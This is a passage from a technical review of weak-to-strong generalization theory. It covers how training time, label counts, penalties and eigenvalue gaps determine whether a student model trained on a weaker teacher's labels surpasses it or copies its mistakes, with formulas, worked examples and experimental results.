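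The number of labels needed for the student to favor the teacher's rule depends on the probability it assigns to that rule at the start. Suppose there are two possible explanations for the labels. Either they are correct except for random mistakes in 10% of cases, or they follow the teacher's exact rule, which predicts every label with certainty. Each weak label then provides an average of 0.47 bits of evidence for the teacher's rule, multiplying its odds by about 1.4. If the rule's mistakes take 100 bits to describe, the student needs about 210 labels to overcome the rule's low initial probability. If they take a million bits, as they might for a small neural network, it needs about 2.1 million.

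The post also gives reasons why a student might still not copy its teacher, including a coin-flip example. The teacher is undecided between two hypotheses, "always heads" and "always tails", and the labels come from sampling each flip separately, which gives a random mixture. A stronger student that also has both hypotheses doesn't necessarily have one for a fair coin, and without it the student can't match the labels. A reader objects in a comment that such a teacher would only produce all heads or all tails. The example also matters less for the proofs discussed here, in which the teacher is a single trained model that always gives the same label to the same input.

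The post's author also points out that a student may need to be much stronger than its teacher to imitate it exactly, just as software that emulates old game consoles needs far more computing power than the consoles had. This can delay imitation, but the author still expects it when the gap between the models is large enough and there are enough labels.

The worry seems right for a student that trains to convergence on ever more labels and can represent its teacher's mistakes. The table for Wu and Sahai's example shows the same result without Bayesian assumptions. But the result describes the limit of many labels, and a student with few labels, or with features that can't represent the mistakes, can stay far from that limit.

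The author proposes limiting the total influence of the weak labels. Treating each label as weaker evidence only slows imitation, so each label's weight has to shrink fast enough that the total stays bounded as labels are added. For linear regression, an ordinary ridge penalty does this. Minimizing the average error plus a fixed penalty is equivalent to a Bayesian update in which each of m labels counts as 1/m of a full observation, so the total stays constant. Stopping gradient descent at a fixed time also bounds the total influence, but fitting the labels exactly does not, because the implicit penalty shrinks as labels are added. The author doesn't say how large the bound should be and concedes that the formal details are rushed.

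## How precisely training must be stopped

How much a badly chosen stopping time hurts the result depends mainly on how far apart the eigenvalues are. In the models with exact formulas, stopping too early is more dangerous than stopping too late.

### The window between two eigenvalues

Medvedev and colleagues' general bound on the student's error, which is Theorem 6.5 in their paper, is useful only for training times well between 1/u and 1/v, where u is the smallest eigenvalue among the target's directions and v the largest among the rest. Requiring the bound to be below L_T gives the times at which the student provably beats its teacher:

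exp(−ut)/(2 − exp(−ut)) < (1 − v²t²)κ·L_T,

where κ is the guaranteed share of the teacher's error that lies outside the target's directions.

In the earlier worked example, u is 1, v is 0.01, κ is 0.9 and L_T is 0.10. The inequality then holds from about t = 1.8 to almost t = 100, so a supervisor who aims to stop at t = 13 can miss by a factor of seven in either direction and still satisfy it.

The window starts near ln(1/(2κL_T))/u and ends near 1/v, so it shrinks as the two eigenvalues get closer. If v is 0.25, the bound guarantees a gain only between about t = 2.1 and t = 3.7, and if v is 1/3, it guarantees none. The bound is conservative here. By the exact formula for the example, the student's error still falls to about 0.057 at t = 3 when v is 1/3.

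A more accurate teacher also narrows the window, since the student has to learn the target more completely before it matches the teacher. With L_T at 0.001, κ at 0.99 and v back at 0.01, the window starts at about t = 6.2 instead of 1.8.

In *What Makes a Strong Model?*, Wu and colleagues measure the tolerance in stopping time by how much of the teacher's noise the student has learned. Their teacher and student have the same error in the strong directions. In the weak directions, the teacher's error is proportional to 1/2 and the student's to 2δ², where δ is the fraction of those directions that the student has learned. The student has lower error than the teacher if δ is below one half, provided that the other errors in their calculation are small.

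Gradient descent learns half of a direction with eigenvalue v by t = 0.69/v, which is t = 69 in the worked example. The student's error is then 0.032, still only a third of the teacher's.

### Bias and variance over time

These are upper bounds, so they can't show when the gain actually ends. Oliveira and Paquette derive formulas for the student's error at every stopping time, using the same random-feature networks as Medvedev and colleagues.

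Let W be the teacher's width and v_j the eigenvalue of direction j. Let a_j² be the share of the target's variance in that direction, so that the shares add up to 1. The formulas depend on a number ν, defined by

Σ v_j/(v_j + ν) = W.

Each term of the sum is close to 1 if v_j is much larger than ν and close to 0 if it is much smaller. About W eigenvalues are therefore larger than ν, which marks the edge of what the teacher has room to learn. The teacher's error is

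L_T = Σ a_j²·ν/(v_j + ν).

The student's error has two parts. Imagine drawing the teacher's random units many times and training a student on each resulting teacher. The first part, the squared bias, is the error of the average of all these students:

B(t) = Σ a_j²·[(ν + v_j·exp(−v_j·t))/(v_j + ν)]².

The second part, the variance, measures how much the students differ from one another because their teachers had different units:

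V(t) = R·F(t), with R = ν·Σ a_j²·v_j/(v_j + ν)².

R is the variance of the teachers themselves, and F(t) is the fraction of it that the students have copied by time t:

F(t) = [Σ v_j(1 − exp(−v_j·t))²/(v_j + ν)²] / [Σ v_j/(v_j + ν)²].

At t = 0 the bias is 1 and the variance is 0, because the student predicts zero regardless of its teacher. The bias then falls and the variance rises. After unlimited training the two add up to exactly L_T. The best stopping time is near the point where the two are equal, and the gain is large if both are far below L_T there.

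The worked example is a simple case of these formulas. The error from the target's direction, (0.1 + 0.9·exp(−t))², is the bias, and the error from the residue is the variance, with R = 0.09.

Oliveira and Paquette assume, without proving it, that the errors of actual ReLU networks approach these formulas as the number of input dimensions d grows. The assumption includes the Gaussian universality that Medvedev and colleagues also use. Simulations with 8, 16 and 28 input dimensions, a degree-2 target and a teacher of width d³ closely matched the formulas.

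### Five phases

For ReLU networks with inputs on a sphere, the eigenvalues come in groups, with about d^k spherical harmonics of degree k that each have an eigenvalue of about 1/d^(k+1). The student therefore needs a time of about d^(k+1)·log d to learn the components of the teacher's labels up to degree k. Stopping at degree γ means training for a time of about d^(γ+1)·log d.

Suppose the target has a single degree k and the teacher's width is W = d^α, so that the teacher can learn the target if α is above k. L_T is then about d^−(α − k). Oliveira and Paquette find five phases:

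| Teacher's width and stopping degree | L_S | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| α ≤ k | Order 1 | The teacher is too narrow to learn the target |
| α > k, γ below k | Order 1 | The student stops before it learns the target |
| α > k, γ from k to (α + k)/2 | L_T² | The bias is as low as it can go and the variance is no larger |
| α > k, γ between (α + k)/2 and α | L_T^ρ, with ρ between 1 and 2 | The student has copied some of the teacher's variance |
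| α > k, γ at or above α | L_T | The student has copied the teacher's variance |

In the fourth phase, ρ = (3α − k − 2γ)/(α − k). At the boundary between the third and fourth phases, an extra factor of (log d)² can appear.

For a teacher of width d⁵ and a target of degree 2, L_T is of order d⁻³. The teacher is wide enough for the harmonics of degrees 1, 2 and 4, but not for the roughly d⁶ harmonics of degree 6. Nearly all of the teacher's variance is in degree 6 and above, and only about 1/d² of it is in degree 4.

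A student that stops at degree 1 has barely begun to learn the target, and its error is of order 1. At degree 2 it has learned the target and copied almost none of the teacher's variance, so its error is L_T², or d⁻⁶. At degree 4 it has also copied a 1/d² fraction of the variance, so its error is d⁻³/d² = d⁻⁵, or L_T^(5/3). At degree 6 it has copied most of the variance and improves on the teacher by at most a constant factor.

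### How many times too long

The next table converts degrees into training times, ignoring constants and logarithms. The rows between two degrees come from evaluating F(t) at intermediate times.

| Training time | Multiple of the degree-2 time | Multiple if d = 32 | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| d² (degree 1) | 1/d | 1/32 | Order 1 |
| d³ (degree 2) | 1 | 1 | d⁻⁶ |
| d^4.5 | d^1.5 | 181 | d⁻⁶ |
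| d⁵ (degree 4) | d² | 1,024 | d⁻⁵ |
| d⁶ | d³ | 33,000 | d⁻⁵ |
| d⁷ (degree 6) | d⁴ | 1 million | d⁻³, the same as the teacher |

With 32 input dimensions, the student could train about 180 times too long without losing the quadratic gain, and tens of thousands of times too long before the gain began to disappear altogether. (ReLU's actual constants bring the last multiple down from a million to roughly 100,000.)

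There is much less room to stop early than to stop late. For this teacher, Oliveira and Paquette set the degree-2 stopping time at 8·ln(d)/u, where u is the eigenvalue of the degree-2 harmonics. According to the bias formula, the student remains worse than its teacher until about 1.5·ln(d)/u, so stopping before then, at just under a fifth of the recommended time, loses the gain completely. The unlearned part of the target shrinks exponentially with time, while the variance copied from the teacher grows only as a power of time, so a supervisor who is unsure should lean towards training longer.

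But the teacher in the example has 32⁵, or about 34 million, random units for only 32 inputs. In the simulations by Medvedev and colleagues with 32 input dimensions, the target was linear and the teachers had at most 256 units. Those teachers were too narrow to learn the 527 harmonics of degree 2, the next group after the target, so most of their mistakes were in that group. The eigenvalues of the two groups differ by a factor of about 50, so the student begins to copy the teacher's mistakes substantially after about 50 times as long as it needs to learn the target. There is no second, larger margin from degree 6.

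The margin for stopping also depends on the activation function. ReLU has no harmonics of degrees 3, 5 and so on, which leaves wide gaps between the groups. A sigmoid with a typical bias term has harmonics of every degree. Oliveira and Paquette prove that the quadratic gain is still possible with such activations. But with a teacher of width d⁵ and a degree-2 target, the teacher's variance would extend down to degree 5, and the student would lose the gain after d³ times the degree-2 time instead of d⁴ times.

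The bound from Medvedev and colleagues makes the window look narrower than these formulas do. For the same teacher and target, it shows only that the student's error at degree 2 is at most about d⁻⁴, and shows no gain at degree 4. It guarantees a gain only when W is larger than d⁴, although by the formulas d² is enough. But the bound holds for actual random networks of a fixed input dimension and doesn't need the universality assumption.

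### Targets with more than one part

A target with parts of several degrees has no single ideal stopping time, but if the teacher is wide enough to learn every part, there is still a safe range of stopping times. Let k be the highest degree in the target. Oliveira and Paquette prove that a student that stops anywhere from degree k up to, but not including, degree α has error at most about L_T/d^(α − k), however the target's variance is divided among the degrees.

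Stopping before degree k is riskier because the student misses the highest-degree part of the target entirely, so its error is at least the variance of that part. The student still improves on the teacher if this variance is negligible compared with L_T, but that condition is hard to meet when the teacher is very accurate.

For example, suppose the teacher has width d⁵ and the target is almost entirely of degree 2, but 1/d² of its variance (0.1% for d = 32) is of degree 4. The teacher's error L_T is still of order d⁻³. A supervisor who overlooks the degree-4 part would stop at degree 2, which gives the largest possible gain when the target is purely of degree 2. Here it leaves the student with an error of order d⁻², about d times the teacher's. Stopping at degree 4 gives an error of order d⁻⁴, about 1/d of the teacher's.

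No stopping time gives the quadratic gain when the degree-4 part has only about 1/d⁵ of the variance, even though each part would allow one if it were the whole target. Until the student learns the degree-4 part, its error is at least that part's variance, d⁻⁵. By the time it has learned the part, it has also copied about d⁻⁵ of the teacher's variance from the dominant degree-2 part. The lowest error it can reach is therefore L_T^(5/3), or about d⁻⁵, while a quadratic gain would require d⁻⁶.

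A part of the target that the teacher can't learn reduces the student's gain more. Oliveira and Paquette consider a teacher of width d³ and a target whose degree-4 part has a share c/d of the variance, for a constant c. The teacher learns the degree-2 part with an error of about 1/d and learns almost nothing of the degree-4 part, so its total error is still only about 1/d. Early stopping can remove the degree-2 error, but the c/d error remains at every stopping time because the weak labels contain almost no information about the degree-4 part. The student therefore improves by at most a constant factor, even though the teacher's error shrinks to zero as d grows.

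So the best stopping time depends on the target, which the supervisor doesn't know. In this model, however, the supervisor can avoid some of the guesswork, because the edge of the teacher's capacity depends only on the teacher's width and the eigenvalues, both of which the supervisor could measure. Stopping at the last degree before that edge gives some gain for every target that the teacher is wide enough to learn. With a teacher of width d⁵, that means stopping at degree 4. On a pure degree-2 target, this raises the error from L_T² to L_T^(5/3), but it protects against the loss in the example with the small degree-4 part.

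This rule relies on the teacher's mistakes coming only from its limited width. A real teacher also makes mistakes because its training data were scarce or wrong, and those mistakes may lie in directions that the student learns much earlier.

### Stopping early in classification

Geng, Hansen and Li (2026) study classification with linear models in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization is Nearly Inevitable (in Linear Models)*. According to PulseAugur's *Linear models exhibit weak-to-strong generalization, challenging prior theory*, a machine-written summary of the paper, a gain is nearly inevitable in standard logistic regression under certain data distributions, even when the student has no more capacity than its teacher. The result is for a finite training time, and Zeinalpour and Najafi note that it relies on stopping before convergence.

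A small example shows how early stopping can help. Let the input have two independent Gaussian features, x₁ with variance 1 and x₂ with variance 0.25, and let the true label be the sign of x₁. The teacher answers with the sign of x₁ + 2x₂. The two terms have equal variance, so the teacher is right 75% of the time. A student starts from zero and trains on unlimited yes-or-no labels from the teacher. Its first small step gives each feature a weight proportional to the feature's variance times the teacher's weight, so the student then predicts the sign of x₁ + 0.5x₂, which is right 92% of the time.

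With unlimited labels, long training undoes this gain. The logistic loss can approach zero only if the student agrees with the teacher on almost every input, so the student's rule converges to the teacher's and its accuracy falls back to 75%.

The gain requires some restriction on the data. If both features had the same variance, every training step would point in the teacher's direction, so the student would never outperform the teacher. If the true label were the sign of x₂ instead, the student would be right only 58% of the time early in training, compared with 75% for the teacher.

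### A student that already knows something

Geng, Hansen and Li describe weak-to-strong generalization as a strong model surpassing its weaker teacher and even improving on its own abilities. The strong model must therefore start with some abilities, so its stopping problem differs from that of a student that starts from zero.

The effect is easy to calculate for squared error with equally strong features. Suppose the student starts with an error of 0.1 and the teacher has an error of 0.4, and the errors in their weights are unrelated, which in high dimensions makes them nearly perpendicular. Training on unlimited weak labels moves the student's weights in a straight line toward the teacher's. After a fraction s of the distance, the student's error is

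0.1(1 − s)² + 0.4s².

The student's error is lowest at s = 0.2, where it is 0.08. The student has improved on its starting point by learning from a much worse model, because a little of the teacher's independent information averages out some of the student's mistakes. At s = 0.4 the error is back to 0.1, and it then keeps rising toward 0.4.

If the eigenvalues are 1, those two points are at t = 0.22 and t = 0.51. The student beats its teacher at every finite time, but it improves only during that first short stretch. All the features are equally strong, so there is no eigenvalue gap to lengthen the stretch.

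The pretrained student that Moniri and Hassani studied can also forget the hard part of its task if it is trained for a long time. They don't calculate how many steps that takes, and the early-stopping theorem in *From Linear to Nonlinear* doesn't specify how far past its stopping time a student can safely train.

### When the number of labels matters more than the time

A student that has converged doesn't change if training continues, so the proofs for interpolating students don't depend on a stopping time. Wu and Sahai state their conditions for success and failure in terms of the eigenvalues and the number of weak labels, m, and the window that Zeinalpour and Najafi find is also a range of m. Like the right stopping time, the right m is unknown, because it depends on the target, the noise and how quickly the eigenvalues fall, but nobody has to monitor it during training.

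When labels are scarce in Wu and Sahai's model, the student's first gradient step and its exact fit give nearly the same classifier, so the stopping time hardly matters. In the running example with 10,000 weak labels, gradient descent fits the labels at a rate of about 4,200 along the favored features and about 3,200 along all other patterns in the labels. Because these rates are so similar, the student learns both at nearly the same time. The same rough calculation as before gives the student an accuracy of about 85% after its first small steps and 83% at convergence.

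With 10 million weak labels, the student fits the favored features at a rate of about 1,000 and the ordinary patterns at rates between about 0.6 and 8. The explicit ridge penalty of about 300 that raised its accuracy from 58% to 96% corresponds to stopping at about t = 0.003, so stopping then should work about as well. The student would fit most of the ordinary patterns between t = 0.1 and t = 2, so it could train until about t = 0.1, roughly 30 times as long as t = 0.003, before it began to copy its teacher substantially.

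## How much the student can gain under each regime

In the worked example with a teacher error of 0.10, the best stopping time gave the student an error of 0.0106, slightly more than the square of the teacher's error. Medvedev and colleagues prove that no stopping time could have given a much lower error, and that the same limit holds for a broad class of students, whatever their features.

### The quadratic limit

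The proof uses one property of training, which is that it produces a shrinkage-optimal model. This means that multiplying all the model's predictions by a number between 0 and 1 can't bring them closer to its training target, on average over all possible inputs. Gradient flow from zero has this property at every stopping time, because in each eigendirection the model's coefficient lies between zero and the target's, so shrinking it moves it further from the target. Ridge regression on unlimited data has the property for the same reason.

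Each function can be treated as a vector whose squared length is its average squared value, scaled so that the truth has length 1. A teacher that is shrinkage-optimal with respect to the truth must lie in the ball whose diameter runs from zero to the truth. A student that is shrinkage-optimal with respect to the teacher must lie in the smaller ball whose diameter runs from zero to the teacher. The student's error is therefore at least the squared distance from the truth to the nearest point of that smaller ball.

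For a teacher on the surface of its own ball, the squared length is 1 − L_T. The center of the student's ball is then at distance ½√(1 + 3L_T) from the truth, and its radius is ½√(1 − L_T). Subtracting and squaring gives

L_S ≥ ¼(√(1 + 3L_T) − √(1 − L_T))² ≥ ¾L_T².

A teacher inside its ball with the same error is shorter, which leaves the student further from the truth.

For an accurate teacher, the exact limit is close to L_T² (0.0092 when L_T is 0.10). The factor of ¾ is exact only when L_T is 2/3, where the limit is 1/3 and a student can reach it. Suppose the teacher has a single feature whose correlation with the truth is 0.577, which gives it an error of 2/3. A student whose only feature is the truth itself learns a third of the truth and has an error of 4/9. A student whose only feature points about 19 degrees away from the truth, toward the teacher's feature, fits more of the weak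 labels and has an error of 1/3.

Random-feature students can't use this trick. In the formulas of Oliveira and Paquette, the student's error is at least L_T², the square of the teacher's error, at every stopping time and for any activation and target. L_T is a weighted average, over the target's directions, of the fraction the teacher misses. The student's error is at least the same average of the squared fractions, and an average of squares is never below the square of the average. That average equals L_T² only if the teacher misses the same fraction in every direction. If it misses 1% of one half of the target and 19% of the other half, L_T is 0.10 and L_T² is 0.01, but the student's error is at least 0.018.

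### Which students the limit covers

The limit holds for any features, including pretrained features that suit the task perfectly. It also holds for students trained on unlimited weak labels with any convex penalty that is smallest at zero, or restricted to any convex set of models that includes the zero function. Moniri and Hassani's student, which is barely penalized in the direction of the truth, is one of these students, and its error of L_T² is about as low as the limit allows.

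The limit doesn't cover a student that fine-tunes a pretrained output layer from its existing weights, or one with a penalty on the distance from a pretrained model. Such a student can already be accurate before it trains on the teacher's labels. Medvedev and colleagues compare it to a Chinese speaker who learns to pronounce Chinese colleagues' names from a teacher who doesn't speak the language. For example, the student described earlier started with an error of 0.1 and reached 0.08 under a teacher with an error of 0.4, while the limit for that teacher would be 0.126.

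The quadratic limit also requires the teacher to be shrinkage-optimal, and a teacher that has fitted noise often isn't. In Moniri and Hassani's setting, with an unpenalized teacher and unlimited weak labels, the best ridge penalty gives the student an error of L_T/(1 + L_T). For L_T = 0.9 that is 0.47, well below the limit of 0.65. So the quadratic limit applies to teachers whose mistakes come from limited capacity, and much larger gains are possible when the mistakes come from noise.

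### Chains of students

Perhaps a second student, trained on the first student's labels, could do better. The limit above doesn't rule this out, because a student that is shrinkage-optimal with respect to its own teacher need not be so with respect to the original one. Medvedev and colleagues therefore use a weaker property that does pass along a chain, which is that no student is longer, as an arrow, than the model that taught it. Every student's length is then at most √(1 − L_T), so even one that points exactly at the truth falls short of it:

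L_S ≥ (1 − √(1 − L_T))² ≥ ¼L_T².

| Teacher's error L_T | Lowest possible error, one student | Lowest possible error, any chain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.65 | 0.47 |
| 0.5 | 0.19 | 0.086 |
| 0.1 | 0.0092 | 0.0026 |
| 0.01 | 0.000099 | 0.000025 |

A long chain of students with well-chosen features can approach the last column. With L_T = 0.10, a student whose only feature is the truth has an error of 0.010. Adding an intermediate student, whose only feature lies halfway between the teacher's function and the truth, lowers the final error to 0.0057. With ten students that each turn a tenth of the way from the teacher's function to the truth, the final error is 0.0032. Each projection shortens the function, but many small turns shorten it less in total than one large turn.

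Choosing such features requires knowing the ground truth. If all the students share the same eigendirections, as very wide random-feature students do, a chain of students can't raise a coefficient that the teacher made too small. In the worked example, further students could remove the remaining residue, but the error would never fall below 0.010.

### From near chance to near perfect

Medvedev and colleagues conclude that a student can't turn a teacher that is slightly better than chance into an accurate model. Wu and Sahai, who use a different measure of error, prove that an interpolating student can.

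Medvedev and colleagues measure squared error, which depends on the size of the predictions, while Wu and Sahai measure how often the prediction has the right sign, which doesn't. Suppose a student's output is 0.01 times the true signal plus noise of size 0.0001. Its squared error is about 0.99², or 0.98, hardly better than always predicting zero. But its signal is 100 times as large as its noise, so by Wu and Sahai's formula its accuracy is 1/2 + arctan(100)/π, or 99.7%.

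The running example from their model behaves the same way. With 10,000 weak labels, the student's output is about 0.038 times the true feature plus noise of size 0.022. The student is right 83% of the time, but its squared error against correct answers of +1 and −1 is 0.94. Multiplying its output by about 16 would lower the squared error to 0.52 without changing any yes-or-no answers. The teacher is right 56% of the time, and its squared error is 0.986 even with its labels scaled to the best size. For a teacher with that error, the limit on a student's error is 0.87, and the rescaled student would be far below it.

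The student can't do this rescaling from the weak labels, because it can't tell from them how often the teacher is right. The true signal is only a small part of those labels, and the student can learn its direction but not its size. This doesn't matter in a yes-or-no task, but it does in regression, where the student is missing a single number. If the student's output is 0.01 times the signal, one noise-free true label would usually be enough to find a factor close to 100, which would reduce its squared error from 0.98 to about 0.0001.

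### Whether the limit covers an exact fit

Scale explains the large gap between the two results, but the theorem doesn't strictly cover Wu and Sahai's student. The theorem assumes shrinkage optimality on average over all inputs. A student that interpolates a finite sample can't improve its fit to that sample by shrinking, but its outputs may still be too large on other inputs.

A student trained on a lucky sample can then beat the limit. Suppose there are two features with variances 1 and 0.01, the true weights are (1.5, 0) and the teacher's weights are (1, 5). This teacher is shrinkage-optimal and its error is 0.22, so the limit for a student is 0.042. Suppose also that the student is trained on one weak label, at the input (1, 0.1), where the teacher is right. The student's minimum-norm fit has weights of about (1.485, 0.149) and an error of 0.0002. If the input had been (1, −0.1), the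 student's error would have been 0.45.

Such luck averages out when there are many labels. *High-dimensional Analysis of Knowledge Distillation* (Ildiz, Gozeten and colleagues, 2024) derives the error of a minimum-norm student when the number of weak labels and the number of features are both large and in proportion. This error equals that of a ridge student with unlimited weak labels and a penalty that depends on m and the eigenvalues, plus a nonnegative variance from the finite sample. The ridge student is shrinkage-optimal, so the quadratic limit applies to its error, and the variance can only increase the total. If the teacher is also shrinkage-optimal, the limit therefore applies to the interpolating student too, up to fluctuations that vanish as the model grows. The result assumes Gaussian inputs and eigenvalues that stay away from zero.

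### Where the two regimes meet

In the example from Xue and colleagues, the interpolating student has an error of L_T², and the best early-stopped student has nearly the same error. The two are close because of how the teacher's error divides up.

If a teacher has the lowest possible error for its features, that error is perpendicular to its predictions. Its predictions therefore equal (1 − L_T) times the truth plus a residue of variance L_T(1 − L_T) that is perpendicular to the truth. This holds in both the worked example and Xue and colleagues' example, so in each, a student that drops the residue and keeps the scaled-down truth has an error of exactly L_T².

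Early stopping drops the residue because the student learns it slowly, and exact fitting drops it by spreading it over weak features that have almost no effect on new inputs. On the same problem, Xue and colleagues' student has an error of 0.163 if it stops at t = 5, when it has learned a coefficient of 0.596, and 0.165 if it fits 1,000 weak labels exactly. Neither method can bring the error below 0.16.

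In the worked example the comparison is less even, because the student can represent the residue. The calculation assumes the residue is spread over a very large number of equally weak directions, and uses the formula from Ildiz and colleagues for the interpolating student. The table gives each method's lowest error over all choices of stopping time, penalty or number of weak labels. The limit is 0.0092 and L_T² is 0.0100.

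| Method | Residue at eigenvalue 0.01 | Residue at eigenvalue 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
| Early stopping, unlimited labels | 0.0106 | 0.0100 |
| Ridge penalty, unlimited labels | 0.021 | 0.0106 |
| Exact fit, best number of labels | 0.036 | 0.013 |

All three approach L_T² as the gap between the eigenvalues widens, but the exact fit needs a much wider gap to get close. Its implicit penalty shrinks the truth as an ordinary ridge penalty does, and the fit also keeps some of the residue. At the smaller eigenvalue, the best number of labels is only about 1.5% of the number of weak directions.

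### Learning rates with a ridge penalty

The quadratic limit doesn't apply when the teacher's mistakes come from noisy labels. In that case, it is more useful to compare how fast the student's and teacher's errors shrink as the number of true labels n grows. The earlier result from Wu and colleagues, that a ridge-penalized student can improve at a faster rate than its teacher, relies on formulas for these rates.

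Their setting has eigenvalues 1/k^α, with α above 1, and squared target coefficients 1/k^(1 + 2αr). A larger r puts more of the target in strong directions. Suppose that the teacher effectively fits n^a directions, that the student effectively fits n^b, and that there are m = n^u weak labels. For very wide networks, fixed label noise and r no larger than 1, the errors shrink like n to the power of minus these exponents:

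- teacher: the smaller of 2αr·a and 1 − a
- student, if b is below a: the smallest of 2αr·b, 1 − b and (1 − a) + (u − b).

As before, a model's error comes from the part of the target it misses (the terms with 2αr) and the label noise it has learned (1 − a and 1 − b). The last term comes from the teacher's noise in directions the student doesn't fit. This noise acts like random error in the weak labels, and the student averages it down by fitting only n^b directions to n^u labels.

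If noise dominates the teacher's error, the student has a better exponent exactly when b is above (1 − a)/(2αr) and below both a and u.

In the earlier example, α is 2, r is 1/2 and a is 0.9, so the teacher's exponent is only 0.1. The student's best exponent depends on the number of weak labels.

| Weak labels m | Best b | Student's exponent |
|---|---|---|
| n^0.1 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| n^0.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
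| n^0.9 or more | 0.33 | 0.67 |

The last row gives the fastest possible rate for this target, 2αr/(1 + 2αr), and the student reaches it with fewer weak labels than the teacher had true ones. A wide range of penalties gives some improvement. If n and m are both a million, ignoring constants, any penalty per example between about 10⁻¹¹ and 0.25 gives a better exponent, although the improvement is tiny near the ends of that range. The best penalty is about 10⁻⁴.

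The quadratic limit doesn't apply when a is 1, the case in which the student reaches the fastest rate although the teacher's error never falls. This is because that teacher's predictions are the truth plus noise, and shrinking them would reduce its error.

When noise is not the main source of the teacher's error, the student can improve on the teacher's exponent only if r is above 1/2 and the student is wider than the teacher. Suppose α is 2, r is 1 and the teacher has n^0.3 units. The teacher's error then shrinks like n^(−0.6), and most of it is the same residue that narrow teachers leave in Medvedev and colleagues' model. A wide student that fits n^0.2 directions using n weak labels reaches n^(−0.8), the fastest rate for this target. If the true labels are noise-free, the student's best exponent is about 0.86, so its error is about L_T^1.43, which is within the quadratic limit.

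Wu and colleagues ran simulations with 20,000 features and averaged the results over 25 runs. The results agreed with the theory for noisy teachers, teachers with noise-free labels and well-tuned teachers. No student improved on the exponent of a well-tuned teacher. When the teacher's error stayed constant, a well-tuned student still improved at the fastest rate.

The analysis doesn't cover early stopping, which might do better than a ridge penalty on very smooth targets. With a ridge penalty, the exponent stops improving once the target's smoothness r exceeds 1. For α = 2 and r = 2, it stays at 0.8, while the best possible exponent is 0.89.

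### Learning rates without a penalty

A student that interpolates its weak labels fits about as many directions as it has labels, so b = u. The last term in the student's exponent is then 1 − a, the same as the teacher's. The interpolating student removes at most a constant fraction of the teacher's noise, however many labels it has. This agrees with Zeinalpour and Najafi, whose student is left with (α − 1) times the teacher's noise error.

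However, Wu and colleagues say in their discussion that a nearly unpenalized student also improves the exponent if its number of weak labels is in an intermediate range (between n^0.05 and n^0.9 in the example). This doesn't follow from their theorem and looks like a slip, since their condition requires b to be strictly below u.

Limiting the student's width does work. With n^(1/3) units, or 100 for a million true labels, and at least n^0.9 weak labels, the student reaches the fastest rate in the example with practically no penalty. It can't fit the weak labels exactly because it has far more of them than units. With unlimited weak labels and a teacher dominated by noise, the student improves the exponent only if it is narrower than its teacher, even though it is called the "strong" model.

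Wu and colleagues cite Ildiz and colleagues for the claim that ridgeless linear regression can't improve the exponent. But Ildiz and colleagues compare a minimum-norm student trained on m weak labels with the same student trained on m true labels, not with its teacher.

The weak labels here are also the best possible, designed with full knowledge of the true target. They overstate the target's strong directions to make up for what the student will fail to learn, and understate the weak ones, which the student would only fit as noise. With eigenvalues 1/i², the best labels exaggerate some coefficients by about 20%. A simpler teacher that uses the true coefficients but drops every feature beyond about the m-th also gives better labels than the true ones.

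When the squared coefficients fall off like 1/i^1.5, Ildiz and colleagues' formula gives a student trained on the best possible labels an error about 38% lower than that of a student trained on true labels. Both errors still shrink like 1/√m. Ildiz and colleagues prove that the two exponents are equal for every combination of power laws they consider, apart from one boundary case, if the label noise is small enough. No real teacher can supply better labels, so weak labels can't give a ridgeless student a faster rate than true labels would. The student could still improve faster than a poor teacher, and Wu and colleagues' exponents determine whether an interpolating student does.

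Ildiz and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small labelled photographs, using labels from three small convolutional networks of different sizes. The student was more accurate than its teacher every time, but never more accurate than the same ResNet-50 trained on true labels.

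## What experiments on trained networks show about training length

Neural networks trained on weak labels can lose accuracy as training continues, and the decline can start early. Burns and colleagues documented this in 2023, before most of the theory existed.

### Accuracy can fall within a single pass

Burns and colleagues tracked their students' accuracy against true labels during fine-tuning on the chatbot preference task. Accuracy usually rose throughout training when the student was only slightly larger than its teacher, but when the student was much larger, it often rose at first and then began to fall well before the end of the first epoch (one full pass over the training labels).

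A student in its first epoch has seen each weak label at most once, so memorizing particular examples can't explain the decline. The student must have learned mistakes that follow a pattern across inputs, since purely random mistakes would be unlikely to have this effect.

Burns and colleagues measured how much performance students had lost by the end of training by comparing each student's best checkpoint (a saved copy from some point in training) with its final one. The best checkpoint recovered about 5 percentage points more of the performance gap on the preference task and about 15 points more on the language-classification datasets. If a teacher scores 60% and the ceiling is 90%, 15 points of the gap equal 4.5 points of accuracy. These differences are probably slight overestimates, since the best of many noisy measurements is partly due to luck.

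Burns and colleagues needed true labels to find the best checkpoint. When they used the weak labels to choose the stopping point instead, students on the classification datasets ended about 10 points behind the best checkpoint, recovering only about a third of the performance lost to overtraining.

Adding a loss term that reinforces the student's own confident predictions gave better protection against overfitting to the weak labels. Burns and colleagues designed the term as a regularizer that pulls the student toward what it learned in pretraining. When the student was much larger than its teacher, choosing when to stop with true labels instead of weak ones gained about 15 points in ordinary training, but only about 5 points with the extra term. For small students, training with the term did slightly worse than ordinary training.

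The confidence term uses no true labels during training, but the team checked results against true labels many times while developing its methods. It kept GPT-4 and about half of the classification datasets out of that process, which limits how much those checks could have biased the results.

Burns and colleagues also measured how often student and teacher gave the same answer on test inputs, and this agreement was often noticeably higher than the teacher's accuracy. If a teacher is right on 70% of inputs and the student agrees with it on 80%, they must both be wrong on at least 10%, which is a third of the teacher's mistakes. This suggests that the student copies the teacher's mistakes but doesn't prove it, because two models can independently fail on the same hard questions.

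Larger students agreed with the teacher's mistakes less often than smaller ones, even without early stopping. A large student may therefore fall further from its peak accuracy than a small one and still finish training with fewer of its teacher's errors. Burns and colleagues suspect that pretrained models have trouble fitting the errors of other pretrained models when fine-tuning data are limited.

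### Repeated training on the same weak labels

The later experiments that vary training length mostly agree that the gain shrinks, but they use much smaller models or artificial tasks.

In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) simulated a task in which the correct answer is a fixed nonlinear function of one direction in the input, and the student has to find that direction. Pretraining starts the student closer to the right direction, and they measured how close by the correlation between the two. A student that started at 0.7 or above quickly beat its teacher, and its error levelled off. When training ran to 2,000 steps, the error slowly climbed back toward the teacher's. A student that started at 0.1 never beat its teacher.

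Their theorem explains the fast improvement and the levelling off. The slow climb appears only in the simulation, and they attribute it to the student fitting the teacher's systematic errors.

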